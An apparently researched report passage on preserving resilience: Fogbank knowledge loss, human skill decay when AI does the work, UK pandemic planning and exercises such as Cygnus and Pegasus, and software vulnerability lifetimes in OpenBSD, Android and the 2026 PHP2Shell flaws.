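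NNSA could have avoided much of the trouble by making a little Fogbank every year, but this might have cost more than relearning the process. Counting only the $69 million overrun, continuous production would have saved money if it had cost less than $3.2 million a year, since annual payments of that size from 1990 would have grown to $69 million by 2007 at 3% interest. That is not much for a secret chemical plant that uses a flammable solvent. Including the price of the new plant would raise the limit, although the old one would have needed modernising at some point.

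Another option is to design warheads that do not require the lost knowledge. In 2007 NNSA hoped that a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, would not need an expensive "specialty" material or the unique facilities for making it. Congress ended the funding in 2008. Supporters of new designs had cited Fogbank as evidence that refurbishing old warheads would not work in the long run. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the recovery of Fogbank showed the reverse, because engineers solved the problem once NNSA gave it some priority.

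The recovery shows that lost knowledge can be regained, but NNSA had unusual advantages. Its old warheads remained in service while it worked, and they still contained original Fogbank, which probably helped engineers see how the new material differed. NNSA also had eight years, far longer than a government that had let a vaccine factory lapse would have once an epidemic began. Even the rebuilt Fogbank plant remained vulnerable. A chemical spill in December 2014 closed it for months, and *Purification Facility Remains Shutdown After Chemical Spill* (Jacobson, 2015) reported that production had stopped with no date for a restart.

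## Human skills when AI does the work

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank when production stopped, and the loss became obvious once somebody needed more. When AI takes over a task, people stop practising it but the work continues, so their loss of skill may go unnoticed. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that organisations often discover the value of human ability only when something breaks. An emergency plan that assumes staff can take over from a failed AI system therefore depends on skills that may be declining.

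### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. In a typical study, people learned a task, took a test, and took it again after a period without practice. The table shows the average loss for the 178 results in the main analysis, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores usually differ.

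| Time without practice | Average loss | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | None | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 |

A loss of 1.27 means the average person scores worse than about 90% of people did just after training. The losses do not grow steadily with time, probably because each row covers different tasks. Half of the results come from intervals of a week or less, and 88% come from laboratories, so the results are a weak guide to what an engineer will remember after three years. The differences between types of task are more informative. Performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32, so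 someone out of practice may still work quickly while making more mistakes.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer and much larger review, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It estimates that people who stop practicing lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and after 13 months when measured by speed. If the loss continues at the same proportional rate, people lose 72% of their gain in accuracy and 47% of their gain in speed each year. By comparison, the anthrax vaccine in the US stockpile has a replacement rate of 25%.

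At those rates, people would need a refresher every two months to keep at least 80% of the gain in accuracy, and every four months to keep that much of the gain in speed, if each refresher restores the full gain. Experienced staff can probably wait longer than the novices in most experiments. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations in workplace training, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

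Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter and pass an operating test every year. The shifts add up to 224 to 240 hours a year, or about 12% of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days, which takes far less time. Both rules set the interval at about three months, though neither shows how much practice is enough. The 2025 estimate implies that a newly trained person would lose 27% of the gain in accuracy over three months.

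### Endoscopists who used AI

The best-known evidence that AI speeds up skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From then on, the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

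Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more often male, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex made the fall slightly larger.

Other explanations are harder to exclude because every centre introduced AI, so the study has no comparison group. The doctors were also much busier in the second period, when the study counted 1,382 colonoscopies with and without AI, up from 795. Hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whatever tools they use. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. In Science Media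 Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

A later and larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The trial could have missed a modest loss, since its results for experienced doctors are compatible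 with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors, who found no more polyps with AI than without it, may have paid it little attention and so never come to rely on it. Even a temporary loss would matter in an emergency, because a doctor whose AI has just failed is, like the Polish doctors, working without a tool they still regularly use.

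Other studies are no more alarming. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, although doctors may have improved over such a long period for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results among trainees who had learned with AI, but followed only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish the size or duration of any harm from relying on AI.

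### Pilots and automation

Airlines have had much longer to observe how automation affects skill. Gan and Gan report that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In simulator tests, pilots who relied on automation had retained their physical control skills better than the mental skills that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position. This is consistent with the difference between physical and mental tasks in the 1998 review. In another study, of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did.

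The FAA's advice was hard to enforce. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency was not well placed to tell how often pilots flew manually.

People who start work after AI arrives may never acquire the skill. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than other students on exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the decline. An organisation whose older staff are still competent could therefore lose a skill when they retire, as Y-12 did with Fogbank.

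### The proposal for a human reserve

*Position: Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve so that human society can keep power over critical systems relative to advanced AI. The paper describes two trends that threaten that power. People lose proficiency in tasks they delegate to AI (deskilling), and AI develops abilities beyond those of human experts (supersession).

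Deskilling is a form of skill decay that practice can counter. Supersession is closer to obsolescence, because more practice at checking software line by line will not help if AI writes programs that no person could follow.

The proposal leaves three questions for further study: which threats the reserve should prepare for, how to measure skills, and which policies would maintain them. Until someone answers these, nobody can calculate how many people the reserve needs or what it would cost.

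Gan and Gan offer a way to measure one such skill, the ability to find errors without AI. An organisation can plant known errors among sound cases and count how many its staff catch and how many false alarms they raise. The test needs a fairly large sample, since 100 errors and 100 sound cases could reveal a big shortfall but not a single month's decline. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to competent, trained people, but does not specify how to maintain that competence once AI does the routine work.

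### Why better AI can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan also model an organisation that uses an AI checker to find errors and decides how much its staff should practise finding them unaided. The organisation bears the full loss from every missed error and foresees that unused skills will fade. The results below are simulated.

| Quality of AI checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while AI works | Errors caught when AI first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
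|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Better AI reduces what human skill adds on an ordinary day, so the organisation pays for less of it. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. But if a single missed error during a failure could be catastrophic, a low average miss rate is the wrong target. Requiring the organisation with the best checker to be able to catch at least half of errors during any failure would raise its costs by about 15%.

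Training that begins after a failure starts protects no one until it takes effect. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff lose 10% of their ability each period and help takes four periods to arrive, so the organisation must start with 1.37 times the ability it needs. The 2025 review implies a loss of accuracy of about 10% a month. If staff lost ability at that rate and replacements took a year to train, the organisation would need to start with 3.2 times the required ability. But staff would get practice from working manually during the failure, so the true figure is probably lower.

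### What mandatory practice might achieve

The March 2026 simulation by Park and colleagues estimates how much AI-free work would preserve human ability. It describes people's capability as a number H between 0 and 1 and the share of work they delegate to AI as D. Capability changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which is faster when people do more of the work themselves and slower when they have little skill to build on or little left to learn. The second represents forgetting, which increases as they delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε lets people relearn a little even when they have almost no skill left. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate.

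The researchers simulated 100 people over 200 steps with AI at 0.9 on the same scale. Without mandatory practice, the people's capability settled at 0.159. When they had to do 20% of their work without AI, it settled at 0.305, which is 92% higher but still below 0.5, the level the researchers treat as the threshold for resilience. Nobody has observed these simulated results in a workforce.

Park and colleagues put the loss on AI-free days at about 20% of output, which is what an employer would lose if AI raised output by a quarter. If AI multiplies a worker's output by m, working without it for a share s of the time reduces total output by a fraction s(1 − 1/m), so the loss grows as AI improves. The table shows this loss at the model's practice levels.

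| Work without AI | Long-run capability in the model | Output lost if AI raises output by 25% | Output lost if AI raises output tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.159 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.218 | 2% | 9% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 4% | 18% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 6% | 27% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 8% | 36% |

In the model, capability rises faster at higher levels of practice, so it is better to concentrate practice in fewer people. If everyone does 20% of their work without AI, each person's average capability stays below the threshold. If half the staff do 40% and the rest do none, the lost output is the same, but the half who practise have an average capability of 0.528. This comparison ignores any influence the two groups have on each other. It supports a targeted reserve over an AI-free day for everybody.

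How much practice people need depends heavily on the skill. If they always do a share s of the work and ε is negligible, capability settles at H = 1 − (β/α)(1 − s)/s, or near zero if that expression is negative. Park and colleagues used school mathematics scores from 15 countries to estimate the learning rate α at 0.013 and the forgetting rate β at 0.004. With those values, people must do 38% of the work to keep H at 0.5. For a skill that people forget only one-fiftieth as fast as they learn it, 4% is enough. The school estimates are doubtful because they attribute falling scores to the spread of the internet, although much else changed in schools between 2003 and 2022.

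There are other reasons to distrust the exact numbers. Park and colleagues treat a test that 38% of pilots failed as evidence that average ability had fallen by 38%. They also derive a forgetting rate of 2% a week from the Polish colonoscopy study. At that rate, detection would fall by about 65% in a year if nothing offset the loss, but Okumura and colleagues saw no decline in three years. The model implies that a society that delegated a skill for ten years might need centuries to recover it, yet NNSA relearned how to make Fogbank in about eight years. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the sudden collapse the model predicts.

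### Which skills would still help

The model's AI never exceeds the best human experts, so the model cannot show what practice is worth once AI is far better than they are. Gan and Gan's formulas give a partial answer. Staff with the highest level of skill in the table would raise the share of errors caught from 99.1% to 99.9% when working alongside the best AI checker, and from 12.6% to 75% when that checker is unavailable. The most valuable human skills may therefore be those needed for working without AI, rather than for overseeing it.

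Human skills are useful as a backup only while people can still do the task. Landing an aircraft by hand doesn't become harder because an AI system can do it better, but running an electricity grid by hand does if engineers redesign the grid around decisions that only AI can make fast enough. Keeping operators in practice would then be pointless unless the grid also had a simpler manual mode, so the cost of a human reserve includes maintaining equipment that people can operate.

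People can also check some of an AI system's results without following its reasoning. A technician can test whether water is safe to drink without knowing why the system chose a particular treatment. Knowing how to disconnect a system and run essential services without it also makes people more willing to switch it off. If a hospital cannot function without its AI, its managers will hesitate to switch it off even when they suspect something is wrong.

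### When to let a skill lapse

Societies have given up many skills without regret. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that gunpowder put archers out of work and that printing did the same to scribes. Maintaining every skill that AI replaces would waste people's time, and the waste would grow as AI became more productive.

Some loss of skill may be acceptable in colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that doctors who use AI have a detection rate 6 points lower when they work without it, as in Poland. If the trials compared AI with doctors who still had their original skill, a hospital finds more adenomas than it did before AI as long as it uses AI in at least 43% of colonoscopies. If the doctors in the trials had already lost skill, the share must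 be at least 74%. A routine colonoscopy can also usually wait a few days if the AI fails.

Gan and Gan note that the human reserve can be small or zero if an organisation can safely delay its decisions, suspend the service or use another checker that still works. A second AI system is a weaker backup if it runs in the same data centre as the first or misses the same errors. Staff also catch more errors if the organisation tolerates more false alarms. In their model, the least practised organisation catches 21.5% of errors at the start of a failure when staff wrongly flag 5% of sound cases, and 50.6% when they wrongly flag 20%.

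By these standards, a company could let its staff forget how to format a spreadsheet by hand, because the work can wait and somebody could relearn it in an afternoon. An airline has much less freedom to let its pilots' flying skills lapse, because a pilot cannot postpone the landing when the automation fails.

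## Britain's pandemic plan

The UK government published a strategy for an influenza pandemic in November 2011. In 2016, officials tested the country's plans in a large exercise and wrote down what needed fixing, but a public inquiry later found that most of it remained unfixed when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. The government abandoned the 2011 strategy at that point and did not formally replace it until March 2026.

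### What the 2011 strategy assumed

The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* replaced a 2007 framework after the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009. In its worst case, half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of them would die, which is up to about 837,500 deaths in a country of 67 million. The department thought this unlikely and asked local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 deaths, possibly within 15 weeks.

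It also assumed that the virus could not be stopped from spreading, that local measures could not be relied on even to buy time, and that a vaccine would take at least four to six months. The strategy therefore concentrated on treating the sick, keeping services running and managing deaths. The department wrote that planners could adapt it to other diseases, such as SARS, which is caused by a coronavirus.

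To illustrate the economic damage, the department supposed that half of all employees would miss about a week and a half of work, at a cost of £28 billion. This figure excluded the cost of any government response to the disease. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, cites an estimate that government spending on COVID-19 will exceed £376 billion.

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The strategy did not properly consider how to prevent mass infection, which restrictions would be proportionate, or how to protect the economy. A separate programme dealt with dangerous diseases such as Ebola and SARS, but only for small numbers of patients, so neither it nor the strategy covered a pandemic like COVID-19.

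The strategy was too narrow from the start, so obsolescence was only part of the problem. A 2005 report by the UK's Health Protection Agency noted that contact tracing and quarantine had controlled the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak without a vaccine or a rapid test. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that planning to cope with a disaster instead of preventing it was a bigger error than focusing on flu. He may be right, though planning to cope was more reasonable for flu, which passes between people within days and leaves little time to trace contacts.

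The focus on flu also determined what the government bought. England spent about £780 million on flu antivirals between 2006 and March 2020, according to figures published by Parallel Parliament. The drugs were sensible insurance against flu but did not work against the coronavirus.

### Exercise Cygnus

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes the 2016 test. For three days in October, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons practised responding to a flu pandemic. Most worked from their usual offices by phone and email, and the exercise was organised around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak that was expected to make up to half the population ill and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise therefore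 tested how the country would cope near the peak, but not whether it could slow the outbreak at the beginning.

Public Health England found that the command structures were sound but that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It recorded 22 detailed lessons, including that officials needed to work out how hospitals would handle a surge of patients, how much spare capacity social care had, and how closing schools would affect society.

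The exercise also showed that some organisations and plans named in the 2011 strategy no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 pandemic, and Public Health England warned that this memory was "currently being lost". Others had written their plans only months before the exercise and had not trained anyone to use them.

Cygnus was one of many exercises that found similar weaknesses.

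| Exercise | Scenario | Main findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipshape, 2003 | SARS | Need for contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity | Later exercises raised the same problems |
| Ebola surge exercise, 2015 | Several Ebola patients in England | Hospitals confident with one patient, but not with several | New treatment centres with eight beds in total for airborne diseases |
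| Alice, 2016 | 50 cases of MERS, another coronavirus disease | Need to plan for more testing and compare quarantine with self-isolation | Nobody received responsibility for the 12 actions, and some remained incomplete |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Severe flu | Plans inadequate for a severe pandemic | 14 of 22 lessons incomplete in June 2020 |

### Why the lessons remained undone

The government's own account, the Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus*, states that actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward". This is compatible with the inquiry's count of eight completed in 44 months, since officials can take an action forward without finishing it. At that rate, all 22 would have taken about ten years.

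A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was set up in March 2017 and was supposed to finish its work by early 2018. It did not meet for a year from November 2018. Civil servants had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team paused everything except those preparations and a few essential tasks. Scotland and Northern Ireland also put pandemic work aside.

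The delay had other causes besides Brexit. A senior official had warned in August 2017 that the health department was not committing enough staff, and the board had already missed its deadline before Yellowhammer took priority. Hallett concluded that the board would have finished late even without Yellowhammer. An official told her that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities. That is about two a year, so a plan that needs several years of uninterrupted work will rarely get it.

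Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, learned more about supply chains, and increased its stocks of critical medicines. These were real benefits, but the government still had to build a mass testing system from scratch.

### Which failures an exercise can catch

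Exercises are good at showing that people do not know a plan. They also show that a plan is out of date, because someone using it will soon ring a number that no longer works or look for an organisation that has closed. Those who take part learn from the exercise, but many of them will later change jobs. If 15% of officials in emergency roles change jobs each year, 39% of the posts will have someone new after three years, and 77% after nine years, the gap between Cygnus and the next national pandemic exercise.

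An exercise can reveal unfinished work, but repeating the exercise does not complete it, just as repeated audits did not fix Canada's stockpile. Hallett found that exercises had become "an end in themselves". She recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, naming who will do what. Publication might have helped after Cygnus. The government did not originally intend to release that exercise's report, and the association representing local councils learned of another exercise, Alice, only in 2022.

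A plan for the wrong disease is the hardest of these failures to catch, because exercises built on the plan's assumptions tend to confirm them. The scenario in Exercise Cygnus started after containment might have worked. Exercise Alice used a coronavirus and led participants to discuss quarantine, but nobody combined its findings with those from Cygnus to ask how the country would stop a new virus that spread widely. Hallett therefore recommends that outside experts challenge the design of exercises and that the country hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

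She also recommended a thorough reassessment of the strategy every three years. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, proposed that such documents carry an expiry date. This would at least make neglect visible, though officials could still renew the date without rethinking the plan. In 2018 and 2019 they planned to "refresh" the 2011 strategy with only minor changes.

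### What exercises cost

If all 950 participants spent three full days on Cygnus, the exercise took 2,850 working days, or about 13 years of one person's work. At an assumed £300 a day, that is £855,000. Planning took much more time. A national team met monthly, the local partnerships met every two weeks, and the health department ran a separate rehearsal in August. If planning and evaluation took three times as much work as the exercise, the total would be £3.4 million. Repeating all of this every three years would cost £1.1 million a year, about 2% of what England spent on flu antivirals in an average year between 2006 and 2023.

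The cost of an exercise is therefore not a strong reason to avoid one. Staff time is a better reason, since the small teams that would plan an exercise also deal with floods and other emergencies. Acting on the results can also cost far more than the exercise, because spare laboratories and hospital beds are expensive and need maintenance.

Some preparations are cheap to maintain. The UK pays researchers to design studies in advance and keep them ready for an outbreak. From 2009 to January 2020, it committed about £3.8 million to nine such contracts, or roughly £380,000 a year. Hallett thought this was too little.

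### The 2025 exercise and the new strategy

The government responded to the inquiry's report in January 2025 and promised a new strategy. It also organised Exercise Pegasus, which a minister called the largest pandemic simulation in UK history in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). On three days between September 18 and October 30, 2025, thousands of participants worked through the emergence of a disease and attempts to contain it and limit its effects. Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus included the early stages, when containment may still be possible. It still used a single disease, although ministers said the lessons would apply to others, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025).

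The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that local partnerships had complained of inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources during an earlier tabletop exercise.

Ministers planned a final phase on recovery for summer 2026 and promised the full findings for the following winter, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. That is more than a year after the third exercise day. The findings would meet Hallett's three-month limit only if it runs from the end of the recovery phase, and then only barely. The early findings did lead ministers to commit to strengthening coordination across government, which they announced with the new strategy in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

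The new strategy groups diseases by how they spread, for example through the air or by insects, instead of preparing mainly for flu. This should make it less likely that two plans will both fail to cover another disease. But the strategy sets out capabilities to build by 2030 and is not a plan for responding to a pandemic, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government approach to implementing the strategy (England only)*. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* reports that officials were preparing a separate response plan, beginning with diseases that spread through the air.

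The government is putting about £1 billion into health protection alongside the strategy, but Pulse Today reported that this covers only the current spending period, in which day-to-day budgets run to 2028–29. The government also planned to train more than 4,000 people a year in emergency roles from April 2025, according to Healthcare Management's *Largest ever national pandemic response exercise planned*. This may help with staff turnover.

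In August 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care also published *Stockpiles of medical products held by DHSC*, a statement on why it stockpiles, what types of stock it holds and what arrangements it has with suppliers. In June 2025 the pandemic stock of protective equipment consisted of £172.9 million of in-date items and £12.5 million of expired items, according to a parliamentary answer cited in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*. The department now sells such equipment to hospitals before it expires wherever possible, which the US stockpile had no authority to do in 2022.

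### Whether plans mainly reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that some disaster plans are "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for disasters they have little experience of, such as a huge oil spill or a nuclear war, and use them mainly to persuade the public and themselves that they are in control. They often do this by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one.

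Much of the British record fits this argument. Officials described the 2011 strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything", and in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hancock told the inquiry he had been reassured that a board was dealing with the lessons of Cygnus, but that board went a year without meeting while he was in office.

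But the government also commissioned an exercise, Cygnus, that showed its plans were inadequate, which suggests it wanted more than reassurance. Ministers then discussed Cygnus in February 2017 without mentioning that conclusion, so they gained little from it.

Others value planning for the working relationships it builds, even when the plan turns out to be wrong. Participants in Cygnus praised the chance to meet and said that organisations outside the health service now understood better how a pandemic would affect them. Yellowhammer offers some support too, since its staff and contacts proved useful in the pandemic, though the ministers who argued this had been responsible for the decision to divert staff. The benefit goes mainly to people who take part, and 34 of the 42 local partnerships did not take part in Cygnus. Clarke's criticism therefore seems more justified for the written strategy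 than for the exercise. A government that wants to maintain these relationships has to keep bringing people together after the plan is written.

### Rehearsing for AI incidents

Governments have also begun to hold exercises for AI emergencies. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gathered more than 50 specialists from government and industry for a four-hour tabletop exercise, where they practised sharing information about a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. After a second exercise that year, CISA published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies and agencies should exchange such information.

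The playbook is a useful result because companies would probably notice many AI incidents before any government did. But the June exercise took about 25 working days of participants' time, less than 1% of what Cygnus took, and covered only cybersecurity. It did not test whether officials would know what to do if a company lost control of an AI system or someone used AI to start an epidemic. Treating those emergencies as larger cyberattacks would repeat the mistake of treating every pandemic as flu. An AI playbook also needs revising more often than every three years, because the systems and the people responsible for them change quickly.

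## Software secured against AI-assisted attack

Software does not wear out, so a copy of a program from 1998 still contains every mistake its programmers left in it. Some of these mistakes are vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider misuse the program. A vulnerability may do no harm for ten years, then become dangerous on the day an attacker learns of it. A repair permanently removes it from every copy that is updated. Unlike a mask or a bridge, software can become safer with age if its developers remove old flaws faster than they add new ones.

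### How long flaws survived in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long given priority to security, so any improvement in security with age should be visible there. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied 140 vulnerabilities that became known between May 1998 and November 2005, merging the project's own list with four public databases. They dated the end of each flaw to the first report or the first attempted repair, whichever came earlier. They dated its beginning by searching older versions of the source code by hand for the faulty lines, and chose the earliest possible date when they were unsure.

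Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the version released in May 1998. At least 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since then, so the old code had flaws roughly in proportion to its size. Half of the 87 took more than 2.6 years to find. The true median must be longer, because some flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended.

Reports of the original flaws did slow down, from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model in which the rate fell from one every 20 days to one every 42 days. The model implies that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 in place after seven and a half years of work by unusually careful developers. This estimate is shaky because only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data well. Nobody recorded how hard people were searching either,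 so the decline may reflect less searching rather than fewer remaining flaws.

Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, was more pessimistic. For three of the four operating systems he studied, he could not rule out that people find flaws at a constant rate for long periods, in which case patching hardly reduces the number that remain. Ozment and Schechter replied that his database did not reliably show when each flaw had entered the code, and later evidence favours them. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became safer with time, but today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

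### Memory-safe code in Android

Google has tried to get its programmers to write new code in memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Kotlin. In older languages such as C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that a program uses only the memory it has reserved and stops using it after giving it back. If the programmer makes a mistake, an attacker's data may overwrite something important, and in the worst case the attacker can make the computer run their own instructions. Memory-safe languages enforce these rules automatically, either by rejecting a faulty program before it runs or by stopping it when it breaks a rule.

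Android, Google's operating system for phones, contains a large amount of C and C++ code. Around 2019, its developers began moving new work to memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. This addressed the main source of memory errors, which was recent code. Google (2024) calculated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. That difference corresponds to finding and fixing between 22% and 33% of the remaining flaws each year. These annual rates are approximate because they assume a constant rate, which did not fit the OpenBSD data.

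Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and in 2025 they fell below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The number of memory errors also dropped, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024 (Dark Reading, *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer*, 2024), so their share didn't shrink simply because other flaws multiplied.

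These figures imply that Android's other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 a year to about 114, an increase of roughly 60% in five years. The code itself grew a little faster, if it doubled every six years as Google assumed in its simulation. Memory-safe languages therefore did little or nothing about other mistakes, such as letting an app read files without permission. Google considers memory errors more serious, because attackers can use them in more ways and exploit them more often.

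Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on one flaw in about 5 million lines, and the developers caught it before release. With a single case, the true rate could easily be five times higher. The Rust code is also younger, so fewer of its flaws have had time to surface. Even if the rate is five times higher and half the flaws are still hidden, the gap would be several hundredfold.

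Some risk remains because programmers switch off part of Rust's protection in about 4% of the code, for instance to control hardware. The flaw that nearly reached users was in such code. One of Android's older defences would have prevented attackers from exploiting it, which is a good reason to keep those defences.

Besides being safer, Rust may take less work to use than C++. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and developers reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Engineers may have chosen Rust for easier jobs, so the choice of language may not explain the whole difference. Still, unlike with most resilience assets, the owner of memory-safe code does not obviously pay more each year to keep the protection.

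### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A patch removes a single flaw, and only from the computers whose owners install it. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. Both were memory errors in the C code of PHP's core.

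The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, gives the history of one of these flaws in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024 one of those developers noticed the first signs of the flaw while fixing a problem from PHP's first outside security audit in years, which a public agency had funded. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several repairs, but each would have broken existing programs, made servers easier to overload, or forced changes to many extensions written by other people. The team decided by consensus and had few members who understood that part of the code, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation called "a structural failure".

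AI-assisted audits ended the delay. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw without any special conditions, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. The foundation's security staff then made the repair their top priority, but it still took 71 days because people had to agree on a repair that would not break millions of websites.

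According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This seems right, but attackers still tried to exploit the flaws before the patches were released. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release.

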